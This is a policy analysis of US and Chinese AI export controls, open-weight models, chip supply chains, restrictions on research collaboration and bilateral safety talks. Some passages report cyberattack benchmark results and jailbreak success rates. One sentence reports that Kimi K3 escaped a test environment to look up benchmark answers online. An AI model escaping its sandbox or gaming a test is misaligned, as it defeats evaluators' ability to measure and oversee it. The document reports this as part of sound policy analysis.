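On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official notice, lists large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries invited public comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient, the destination and the intended use.

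In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson explains how the final rules would work. China would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require licences for technology that helps find software flaws. The exemptions are broad:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |
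| New open-source release | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Use through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Running a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| Running it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

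China's draft therefore lets foreigners use Chinese models over the internet, which is the kind of access Washington restricted in June, but requires companies to get permission before transferring the underlying technology. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of an export than the American restriction is. The ministries gave the public a month to object, although the registration duty took effect immediately. The exemption for online use also suits Beijing, because foreign customers can lose access to a service run from China but not to model weights they already have.

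The draft could keep specialised attack tools from spreading, which the spokesperson said was one of its purposes. It would do less to restrict a capable general model that is also good at hacking. An automatic licence gives officials a record of an open release but little opportunity to stop it, and nobody can withdraw the model once it is released.

### Models or chips?

Which control does more for safety depends on who might cause the harm and where the model is running.

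| Source of harm | Restricting access to the model | Restricting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Spies using an American model over the internet | Can stop them if the developer recognises them | Does almost nothing |
| Criminals running a downloaded model | Comes too late | Does little, because they need few chips |
| A rival developer training on American answers | Removes a source of examples | Limits the training itself |
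| A government running millions of copies of its own model | Does nothing | Limits the number of copies |

The Chinese spying campaign of 2025 belongs in the first row, because Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts. Access controls also work within hours and are easy to reverse. They do the most good when they target dangerous behaviour, such as repeated attempts to break into other people's networks, rather than nationality, which reveals very little about intent.

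A downloaded model can run on far fewer chips than the roughly 760 H100s at which the remote-access rule begins to apply. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If a compressed version needs half a byte for each, it takes up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fit on 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Three ordinary eight-chip servers would therefore be enough to run a copy. Chip controls can't prevent that, but they can delay Chinese developers in building an open model as capable as Mythos. Until then, restricting access to Mythos keeps the hardest attacks it enables rare and gives defenders with access time to find and repair the flaws first.

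## Separate supply chains, open-weight models and third countries

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by November a model as good at hacking was free to download, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two models did about equally well at attacking simulated company networks in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

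American restrictions probably encouraged Chinese companies to release open-weight models, but they were not the main cause. They did more to split the hardware supply chain. Countries that make neither chips nor frontier models also learned from the restrictions that a foreign government can cut off their supply.

### How one supply chain becomes two

Supply chains start to split when buyers fear losing a supplier. In April 2026 testimony published by Brookings, Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee that Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it, and about half of those came from Huawei. Chan said China had been trying to build a chip industry for decades, but the restrictions on Huawei and then the 2022 and 2023 export controls made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole supply chain.

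The one-off cost of moving software off CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, makes a split hard to undo. Suppose that, for the same money, a company gets 100 units of work from Nvidia chips and 70 from Chinese ones. Rewriting its software costs the equivalent of 20 units, and a cut-off would leave it with nothing. If p is the chance of a cut-off, the company switches to Chinese chips when

70 − 20 > 100(1 − p), or p > 50%

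Once its software runs only on Chinese chips, it has to pay the 20 units again to go back. It returns when

100(1 − p) − 20 > 70, or p < 10%

A 60% risk would drive this company away, and it would not return even if a promise cut the risk to 20%. Relaxing a control, as Washington did with the H200, is therefore unlikely to restore the previous market.

Chan describes Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, as more compatible with CUDA, which should make rewriting code cheaper and the split less permanent. If the cost of rewriting fell from 20 units to 5, the company in the example would leave at a risk of 35% and return at 25%. Both Huawei and Nvidia could then win customers more easily. But Chan warns that Chinese developers and chipmakers are now improving their products together in a loop that excludes American technology.

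Models have split much less than chips, because engineers can adapt the same weights to different hardware. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that American and Chinese developers used each other's open models, and that researchers in both countries mentioned Chinese models at similar rates. American patents, however, often named Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal caution keeps applicants from naming Chinese models they use. This is plausible because researchers at American companies do write about Chinese models, but some companies may also be keeping those models out of their products.

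### Why Chinese developers publish their models

Export controls could encourage open release in two ways. Developers who may lose access to American technology have a reason to prefer models that nobody can withdraw. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can let them run its model on their own machines by releasing the weights.

Jin and colleagues used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to look for the first effect. They counted how often users copied projects related to language models around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among users they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States.

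The study's weak point is that it counted copies made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours probably cover 18 of the 24, including working hours in India and Europe and the morning in New York. If the increase had been spread evenly over the day, 75% of the extra copies would have fallen in those hours. The actual share was 92%, so the increase was uneven, but much of it could have come from outside China.

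Copying a project also shows that someone is using open software, not that a company has decided to publish a model. One of the four events was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American chip factories. Jin and colleagues claim only that containment is "associated" with China's turn to openness, and their evidence does not support a stronger claim.

Reasons other than export controls could well explain why Chinese developers release open models. Chinese policy encouraged open innovation as early as 2015, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 promoted open-source communities. Meta had already shown with Llama that an open model could attract developers around the world. Chan adds that American companies earn more from closed models, but free models have made Chinese developers popular with cost-conscious users. Foreign customers who hesitate to send data to a server in China can also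 run an open model privately.

Export controls probably gave these companies more reason to release their model weights, though most would likely have done so anyway. If so, lifting the controls would not persuade Moonshot to keep its weights private, and it would give Moonshot more chips to train its next model.

### Kimi K3 and the limits of removing dangerous data

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of V8 flaws that British and American officials used in July 2026. GLM-5.2, previously the open model most capable of cyberattacks, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark also gives credit for earlier steps, such as reproducing a crash, so Kimi K3 could reach 32% without fully exploiting a single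 flaw. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards had not prevented the attacks, so the gap between what a criminal could do with the American models and with Kimi K3 was smaller than the gap in their scores.

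Moonshot took more care with the next version. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the model's growing hacking skill to security material in its general training data and to security exercises later in training. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts to take control of each target:

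| Model | Flaws exploited in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Moonshot's effort to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills undid about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails on one flaw can try another. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from programming ability, which no developer will remove. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that an attacker could also choose DeepSeek's open model, which scored higher. Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing a comparison that makes its precaution look modest.

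British tests gave similar results. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. It completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. That difference is too small to show which model is better. Each success cost about $42. Neither model could complete the hardest test, which two newer OpenAI models had passed. None of the networks had people defending them.

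AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If strict chip controls add about half a year to the Chinese lag, defenders would have roughly twice as long to fix security flaws. This may be the strongest safety argument about open models for the controls, but it holds only while American companies don't release equally capable open models.

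### No recall and no off-switch

The benefits and the dangers of open weights come from the same properties:

| Property | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy | A hospital keeps its model even if a foreign government objects | The developer cannot recall a model that proves dangerous |
| The model runs on private machines | Users keep their data to themselves | The developer cannot detect or ban an attacker |
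| Anyone can change the weights | Developers can adapt the model to neglected languages | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Anyone can study the weights | Independent researchers can look for flaws and hidden biases | Attackers can look for weaknesses too |

Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can correct such behaviour on its own service, but it cannot recall downloaded weights, so people who have them will keep the old version unless they choose to replace it.

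For most open-weight models so far, the benefits of release have probably outweighed the harms. A model that translates, summarises and writes ordinary code does a lot of good and adds little to what criminals can already do. The balance changes when a model can break into networks on its own, because a few users can then harm many people.

Moonshot responds by staying behind the frontier. It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro is less capable of cyberattacks than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps people check old code that rarely gets a security review. The principle is sensible, but three months is short for a hospital or water company that takes a year to update its systems. A better rule would tie the delay to how quickly organisations fix the flaws found by closed models.

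### Countries in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have split countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access to American chips, countries under US arms embargoes would have had almost no access, and the rest would have faced a cap. For most countries in this last group, including India and Switzerland, the cap was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

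At 18 H100s per copy, 50,000 chips could run nearly 2,800 copies of Kimi K3, which is plenty for using AI. A leading developer would need more, since Woodward and Rogoyski put a typical frontier cluster in 2026 at 100,000 chips. Without special permission from Washington, countries in the middle group could have become large users of AI but not serious competitors.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not cover published weights, so a company could have made its model's weights available to everyone, including users in China, without a licence.

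Before the repeal, Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software industry association, objected that the rule restricted about 150 countries, including India, an American partner. He predicted that these countries would look for other suppliers and that safety would suffer as cooperation broke down. BIS never enforced the rule, so his prediction was never tested.

Shekhar also suggested that Washington offer countries computing power in return for cooperation on AI safety. That would be a better use of American leverage than a cap. But Washington has used such deals mainly against China. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a planned five-gigawatt AI campus.

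The licence requirement of November 2026 brings back part of the middle tier for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Because it exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States, an American cloud company can install chips in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian university can. BIS has a real smuggling problem, especially in Malaysia, but the requirement also covers local buyers with no connection to China. Those buyers can still rent chips from American companies, so they will probably lose more independence than computing power. It is too early to know how many licences BIS will refuse.

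### The affordable parts of sovereign AI

Many governments now want sovereign AI, meaning AI that they control themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski, who studied what smaller countries can manage, conclude that training frontier models is out of reach for nearly all of them but that other kinds of control are not:

| Capability | Approximate cost | What the country gains |
|---|---|---|
| Running open or licensed models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Essential services keep working if a foreign company withdraws its model |
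| Adapting an open model to a national language | Less than $10 million per model | People can use AI that global companies have no reason to build |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials can judge what they are buying |
| Building a cluster of 100,000 chips | $3–5 billion, plus power and skilled staff | A chance to train large models, still on imported chips |

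Even countries with large budgets depend on foreign suppliers. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each, but it will have to import the chips. About 70% of the national projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies may depend on American chip licences instead.

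The cheaper options rely heavily on open models, and many of the best are Chinese. In July 2026 there were reports that Washington might restrict access to them. A start-up association representing 179 founders and companies objected, and so did a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their best work. A government that relies on open models should therefore keep its own copies of the weights and enough machines to run them. Those copies would gradually fall behind what attackers use but still be good enough for routine work such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code.

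### Testing, incident reports and built-in censorship

British and American officials were able to test Kimi K3 without Beijing's help because anyone could use it. A Chinese institute cannot openly test Claude, because Anthropic does not offer it in China. If countries don't share tests, the same model can also pass in one country and fail in another. A Brazilian or Indonesian regulator would then have to choose which foreign standard to follow or pay for its own testers.

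Incidents are harder to track than test scores. Chan warns that a skilled attacker could split a job between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to become suspicious. A reporting system that covers only one country's developers would miss part of such an attack. If the attacker runs a downloaded model, its developer may never learn of the attack, so cloud companies and victims must also have a duty to report. Even a short common form listing the model, its version and what happened would let officials in different countries recognise the same attack.

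For users, the clearest rights problem is censorship that developers train into a model. Chinese companies must follow their government's content rules at home, and they have little reason to train a separate version for export. A student in Nairobi who asks about the Tiananmen massacre may get an answer that follows Beijing's rules. CAISI now compares models by a "CCP alignment score", named after the Chinese Communist Party. In earlier tests, it found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading party narratives as American models. The score is useful but measures only the Chinese government's influence, so countries that buy from both China and the United States should also test American models for political bias.

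Open weights make this censorship easier to fix. The downloaded model does not include the filters on the company's website, and users can retrain it to change whatever censorship remains. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in this way and published the result. Users of closed models from any country cannot do this. But much the same methods can train a model to discuss Tiananmen or to write malware on request, so a developer cannot let users remove the censorship without also letting them remove the safeguards.

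## Restrictions on research collaboration

Much of the knowledge needed to build and test AI moves between countries through people, unlike an open-weight model, which can be sent as a file. Since 2018 the United States has made it harder for American researchers to work with Chinese ones, and China has begun to discourage some contacts too. This has probably lowered the quality of research in both countries, and many scientists of Chinese descent have become afraid to do ordinary academic work. The restrictions have a serious security purpose, but they mostly depend on who a researcher's partners are, even though the danger of sharing AI safety work depends more on its content.

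### Rules on sharing, money and travel

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the deemed-export rule to foreigners in the United States based on their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*. One Chinese student may therefore be free to read a piece of code while another in the same research group needs a licence.

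Most university work avoids the rule through an exemption for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) traces the idea to a 1985 directive from the Reagan administration, which treated openness as an American strength. To qualify, researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A sponsor may still check that a draft doesn't reveal the sponsor's secrets. The exemption covers the results of research but not controlled technology used in it, so a foreign student may need a licence to see confidential design files that a chip company lends to her laboratory.

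The exemption can discourage international teams from keeping dangerous AI findings secret, even though secrecy is the more cautious choice. Suppose a team finds a dangerous technique while testing a model. Its foreign members can take part freely if the team plans to publish everything, but if it decides to keep the technique secret, the Bureau of Industry and Security can apply export controls to the technique, and those members may need licences.

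The US government has increasingly used research funding to restrict collaboration that export law allows. *AAU's Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats (2026)*, a summary by an association of leading American universities, lists the main conditions. Applicants for federal grants must disclose foreign support, and most large science agencies require them to certify that they do not belong to foreign talent programmes that the government considers harmful. The Defense Department also keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a security risk, and Congress has barred the department from funding universities that do fundamental research with those institutions.

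On 17 August 2026 the department told about 30 universities to review all their ties with the roughly 130 institutions on the list, most of them Chinese, and to report by 31 August. *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026) advises against ending partnerships automatically, but a university with two weeks to protect its federal funding has a strong reason to do so.

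Visas are another obstacle. From 2018 Chinese students faced new restrictions and long delays, and officials even discussed banning them altogether, as Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) recount in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

The harshest measure was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. Most of the academic cases were about grant applicants who had not disclosed ties to China. The department formally ended the programme in February 2022.

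China also restricts research collaboration. Its 2021 Data Security Law lets the authorities restrict the transfer of data they consider important to other countries. The Quincy Institute notes that China's five-year plan for 2016–20 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation and the next two plans did not, but it does not conclude that Beijing has lost interest in cooperation. In 2026, though, Chinese scientific bodies withdrew travel funding from researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

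### Fewer joint papers and fewer new arrivals

Joint research by the two countries peaked in 2019. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from an Australian security think tank, uses more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists, but the share has since fallen to just over a quarter. Both countries now publish far more than they used to, so ASPI also calculates an intensity:

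intensity = joint output ÷ √(American output × Chinese output)

If both countries double their output while their joint output stays the same, the intensity of collaboration halves. By this measure, collaboration is gradually returning towards its 2005 level, although the United States is still China's largest research partner.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US-China collaboration in AI also peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The pandemic is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the American share of co-authors on Chinese papers began to fall in 2018, while the European share continued to rise (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, *Scientific Isolation?*, 2025). Chinese researchers also have more potential partners at home. They led 40% of the articles that the Association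 for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice their share in 2020.

The movement of researchers has changed more slowly. Most leading Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States stayed, but ten went to Chinese institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang show how much losing a few can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot. Between the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences, the share of top researchers at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, and the Chinese share rose from 11% to 28%. Some of this shift reflects the growth of Chinese universities and companies, which would have attracted more people anyway.

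A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Aghion and colleagues cite another study, which found that the China Initiative reduced the number of Chinese students in American doctoral programmes. If the trend continues, the United States could run short of new Chinese researchers even if it keeps nearly all its current ones.

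### What scientists lost when collaboration fell

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating grant holders with undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases had a Chinese connection. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) looked for effects on the much larger number of scientists who had simply worked with Chinese colleagues.

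They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had foreign co-authors only from other countries. The average scientist with Chinese co-authors received 384 citations for each year's papers in 2015–18 and 147 for each year's papers in 2019–21. In the comparison group, the average fell from 114 to 48. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so both groups were bound to decline. But the first group's later papers earned 38.4% as many citations as its earlier ones, compared with 42.0% in the second group:

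38.4 ÷ 42.0 = 0.91, a relative loss of about 9%

After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues estimate a loss of 10.5%. The number of papers hardly changed. The gap began in 2019, before the pandemic, and the loss was larger for Asian scientists. In interviews, several scientists said they avoided new projects with Chinese partners and moved to other topics, which took time.

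Citations are an imperfect measure of quality here. The study of doctoral students that Aghion and colleagues cite also found that Chinese authors began to cite American work less. Americans with Chinese co-authors probably had more Chinese readers to lose, so some of the decline in their citations may reflect lost readers rather than worse papers. The study also covers medicine and biology, which depend on NIH grants in a way that AI does not.

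Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans but never with Europeans to those who had often worked with Europeans but never with Americans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6% relative to the second group's, and its papers in the top 5% of journals fell by about 9%. A change in who reads the papers could explain the drop in citations more easily than the drop in top-journal papers. The effect was greatest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated, and the average quality of co-authors also fell, so Chinese researchers could not easily replace the Americans they had lost.

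The total loss is less certain. Aghion and colleagues calculate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the shock, instead of 60,000. This rough estimate assumes that a Chinese researcher who lost one American co-author could publish one fewer paper as a result. Another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect. Even by the larger estimate, China's output in top journals continued to grow.

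The estimated losses per researcher were similar in both countries, but 146,000 Chinese researchers had American co-authors in 2018, while only 99,000 Americans had Chinese ones. Anyone who wants a longer American lead could therefore see these results as a modest success, but this is an inefficient way to gain a lead because it also makes American scientists less productive.

### Suspicion and academic freedom

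Unequal treatment would be a harm even if no research were lost. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Had held federal grants and now wanted to avoid applying | 45% of grant holders |
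| Feared conducting research | 42% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. Nobody has a full list of such scientists to sample from, and the survey was for an organisation that scientists had founded in response to one of the prosecutions. Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people may have been more likely to reply. The scientists also had reasons besides the Initiative to be afraid. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67% of respondents chose government investigations and 65% chose anti-Asian hatred and violence. Even if the true figures were half as high, more than a third of these scientists would have felt unsafe doing their jobs.

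The prosecution of Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, led to the new organisation. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. His students lost a year before prosecutors dropped all the charges.

The deemed-export rule depends on citizenship and immigration status, so it legally treats an American scientist of Chinese descent like any other American. Investigators did not always separate ancestry from citizenship. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes the China Initiative as targeting Chinese scientists with any affiliation to China instead of focusing on espionage. The NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian colleagues, according to *Pandora's Box*.

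Academic freedom can shrink without a formal ban. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. According to Mayer Brown, Congress also considered but did not enact a proposal that would have required some researchers on defence grants to keep reporting their work after they left their university.

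### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS mistakenly excluded part of Chinese industry when it published a handbook that ruled out papers from institutions under American sanctions and linked to a broad government database of them. *Caixin Global's Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants (2026)* names Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected.

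American law did not require this. According to Caixin Global, the US Treasury said in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copy-editing were allowed, although rewriting a paper for a sanctioned party might not be. Export rules also treat a manuscript as published once its author submits it to an open conference intending to make it public. The Entity List therefore does not stop Huawei from submitting such a paper.

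Four days later the organisers reversed the policy. NeurIPS (2026) blamed miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised, and said it had never meant to exclude anyone it wasn't legally required to exclude. By then the China Computer Federation had called on researchers not to submit or review papers. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, had joined the boycott, according to The Standard's article *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

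Even after the apology, the association still refuses to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assesses scientists. A Chinese researcher who had helped to run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. An American error thus gave Chinese institutions a reason to restrict their own researchers. The institutions also began to discuss how to make Chinese AI conferences more competitive, so some of the separation may outlast the dispute.

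### Theft and military laboratories

Few of the China Initiative's cases involved espionage charges, and Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, saw very little evidence that the initiative had uncovered any transfer of trade secrets. This is a strong criticism of the prosecutions, but it does not address the broader security concern that a foreign military can benefit from research its partners share openly and legally.

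Congressional investigators have described how joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships can pass American know-how to the Chinese military. In February 2026 two committee chairmen drew attention to a Stanford professor who had allegedly worked on NASA-funded research with a Chinese university, despite a law against using NASA money for such cooperation. Mayer Brown reports that the professor also held a position at a high-pressure physics centre belonging to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Both the academy and the centre are on the Entity List. About 58 of the professor's papers acknowledged support from the US Department of Energy, and 31 of those had co-authors at the centre.

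If this account is right, American taxpayers helped to pay for research with part of a nuclear weapons organisation. Publishing the results is only a partial defence, because collaborators also learn what a paper mostly leaves out, such as the failed attempts, the practical tricks and the reasons for choosing one method over another. The findings of Aghion and colleagues support this concern. Losing American co-authors would not have hurt Chinese researchers so much if they had been easy to replace.

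Researchers can also struggle to tell which partners are civilian. ASPI says its 2018 investigation found Australian universities working with the Chinese military, often through universities that looked civilian and sometimes with Australian government grants. A researcher who checks only a colleague's name and subject could easily miss these links.

These arguments give governments good reason to keep defence money away from military laboratories and to require scientists to disclose second jobs, but they do not justify treating Chinese descent as a warning sign. A list of institutions is fairer than the China Initiative was, because a scientist can look up a partner before starting a project and the same rule applies whatever her ancestry. Such a list will still include some harmless departments and miss some military ones.

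Restrictions can also redirect Chinese collaboration instead of ending it. ASPI finds that as work with Americans declined, Chinese researchers strengthened their ties with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. These partners probably cannot replace the Americans in most fields, but the United States will know less about the work they do with China.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

AI safety research is unusual because a country may benefit when its rival gets better at it. *America and China Can Make AI Safer (2026)*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, cites American government tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, in which common methods for bypassing safeguards produced harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Anyone can download R1-0528, so its weaknesses can affect people outside China too. But DeepSeek may have lacked motivation more than knowledge,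 since many basic safety methods were already public.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers in working with a rival on safety. The work may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these tests to four areas:

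| Area | Easier to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed practices for national security uses |
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about how much compute a developer used | Details of chips and data-centre security |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A shared computing cluster |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability to attack networks |

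Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols and verification the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification tools can confirm a claim without revealing much else, although a rival could try to build in a way to cheat. The researchers suggest developing these tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of a dangerous ability may also help to develop it. Testers look for ways to get a model's best performance so that they can find out how much harm it could do. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into some reasoning models. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common safety method, can also make the model more useful. A government that shared all its safety research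 could therefore give away part of its lead in AI.

The Foreign Affairs essay proposes sharing some parts of each project and withholding others. The two countries could discuss how to organise a team that attacks a model's safeguards without sharing their most effective attacks. They could compare filters that sit outside a model without revealing how the model works. In a biological test, they could share rules for running the laboratory safely and choosing harmless substitutes, but not the prompts that get dangerous advice from the model. This division is sensible, although a method described without examples may be too vague to be very useful.

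The restrictions have probably prevented few joint safety papers so far. Bucknall and colleagues find that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The indirect effects could be larger. Students who never come to the United States do not join safety teams there, and researchers who have never worked together may find it harder to trust each other's test results in an emergency. None of the studies measures these effects.

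Current rules do not consistently match restrictions to risk. An American university could risk its defence funding by working with a listed Chinese university on a common definition of an AI incident. Yet export law would let the American university publish a new way to bring out a model's dangerous abilities for anyone in the world to read. Congress could reduce the first problem by exempting a short list of low-risk safety topics, regardless of the partner, and leaving research on cyberattacks and biological weapons to case-by-case review.

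The exemption would also have to protect people who make honest mistakes. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 84% of the scientists who wanted to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for errors in forms and disclosures. If such an error could still lead to a criminal investigation, many would avoid Chinese partners even on the safest topics.

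## Safety agreements between rivals, and chips as a means of checking them

Two governments can agree on AI safety even while they discourage their scientists from working together. In 2026 the United States and China set up an AI dialogue, agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and, according to American officials, promised to keep humans involved in military decisions. Washington announced its broadest new chip restriction of the year three days before the last of these agreements. Export controls therefore don't make agreement impossible, but there is little sign that they led to these agreements. Neither side can yet check whether the other keeps its promises. Features built into chips could make some future promises easier to check, but they would also reduce privacy, by an amount that depends mostly on how much they report and to whom.

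### Do controls block cooperation or buy it?

Opponents of strict controls argue that China will not cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold it back. Supporters think pressure gets China to negotiate. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, came close to the second view in June 2026, when he told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech, adds that the two governments had agreed to hold an AI dialogue after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

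A lead in AI does not necessarily give the United States leverage, though, because China might want to talk only to learn what the United States is doing. If export controls do provide leverage, China can be expected at some point to accept a safety measure in order to get a control relaxed or avoid a new one. If they block cooperation instead, China can be expected to refuse or cancel talks after Washington tightens the controls.

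### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology AI.

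The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). None of this was a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent discussed his expectations for the next meeting and said he wanted the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect.

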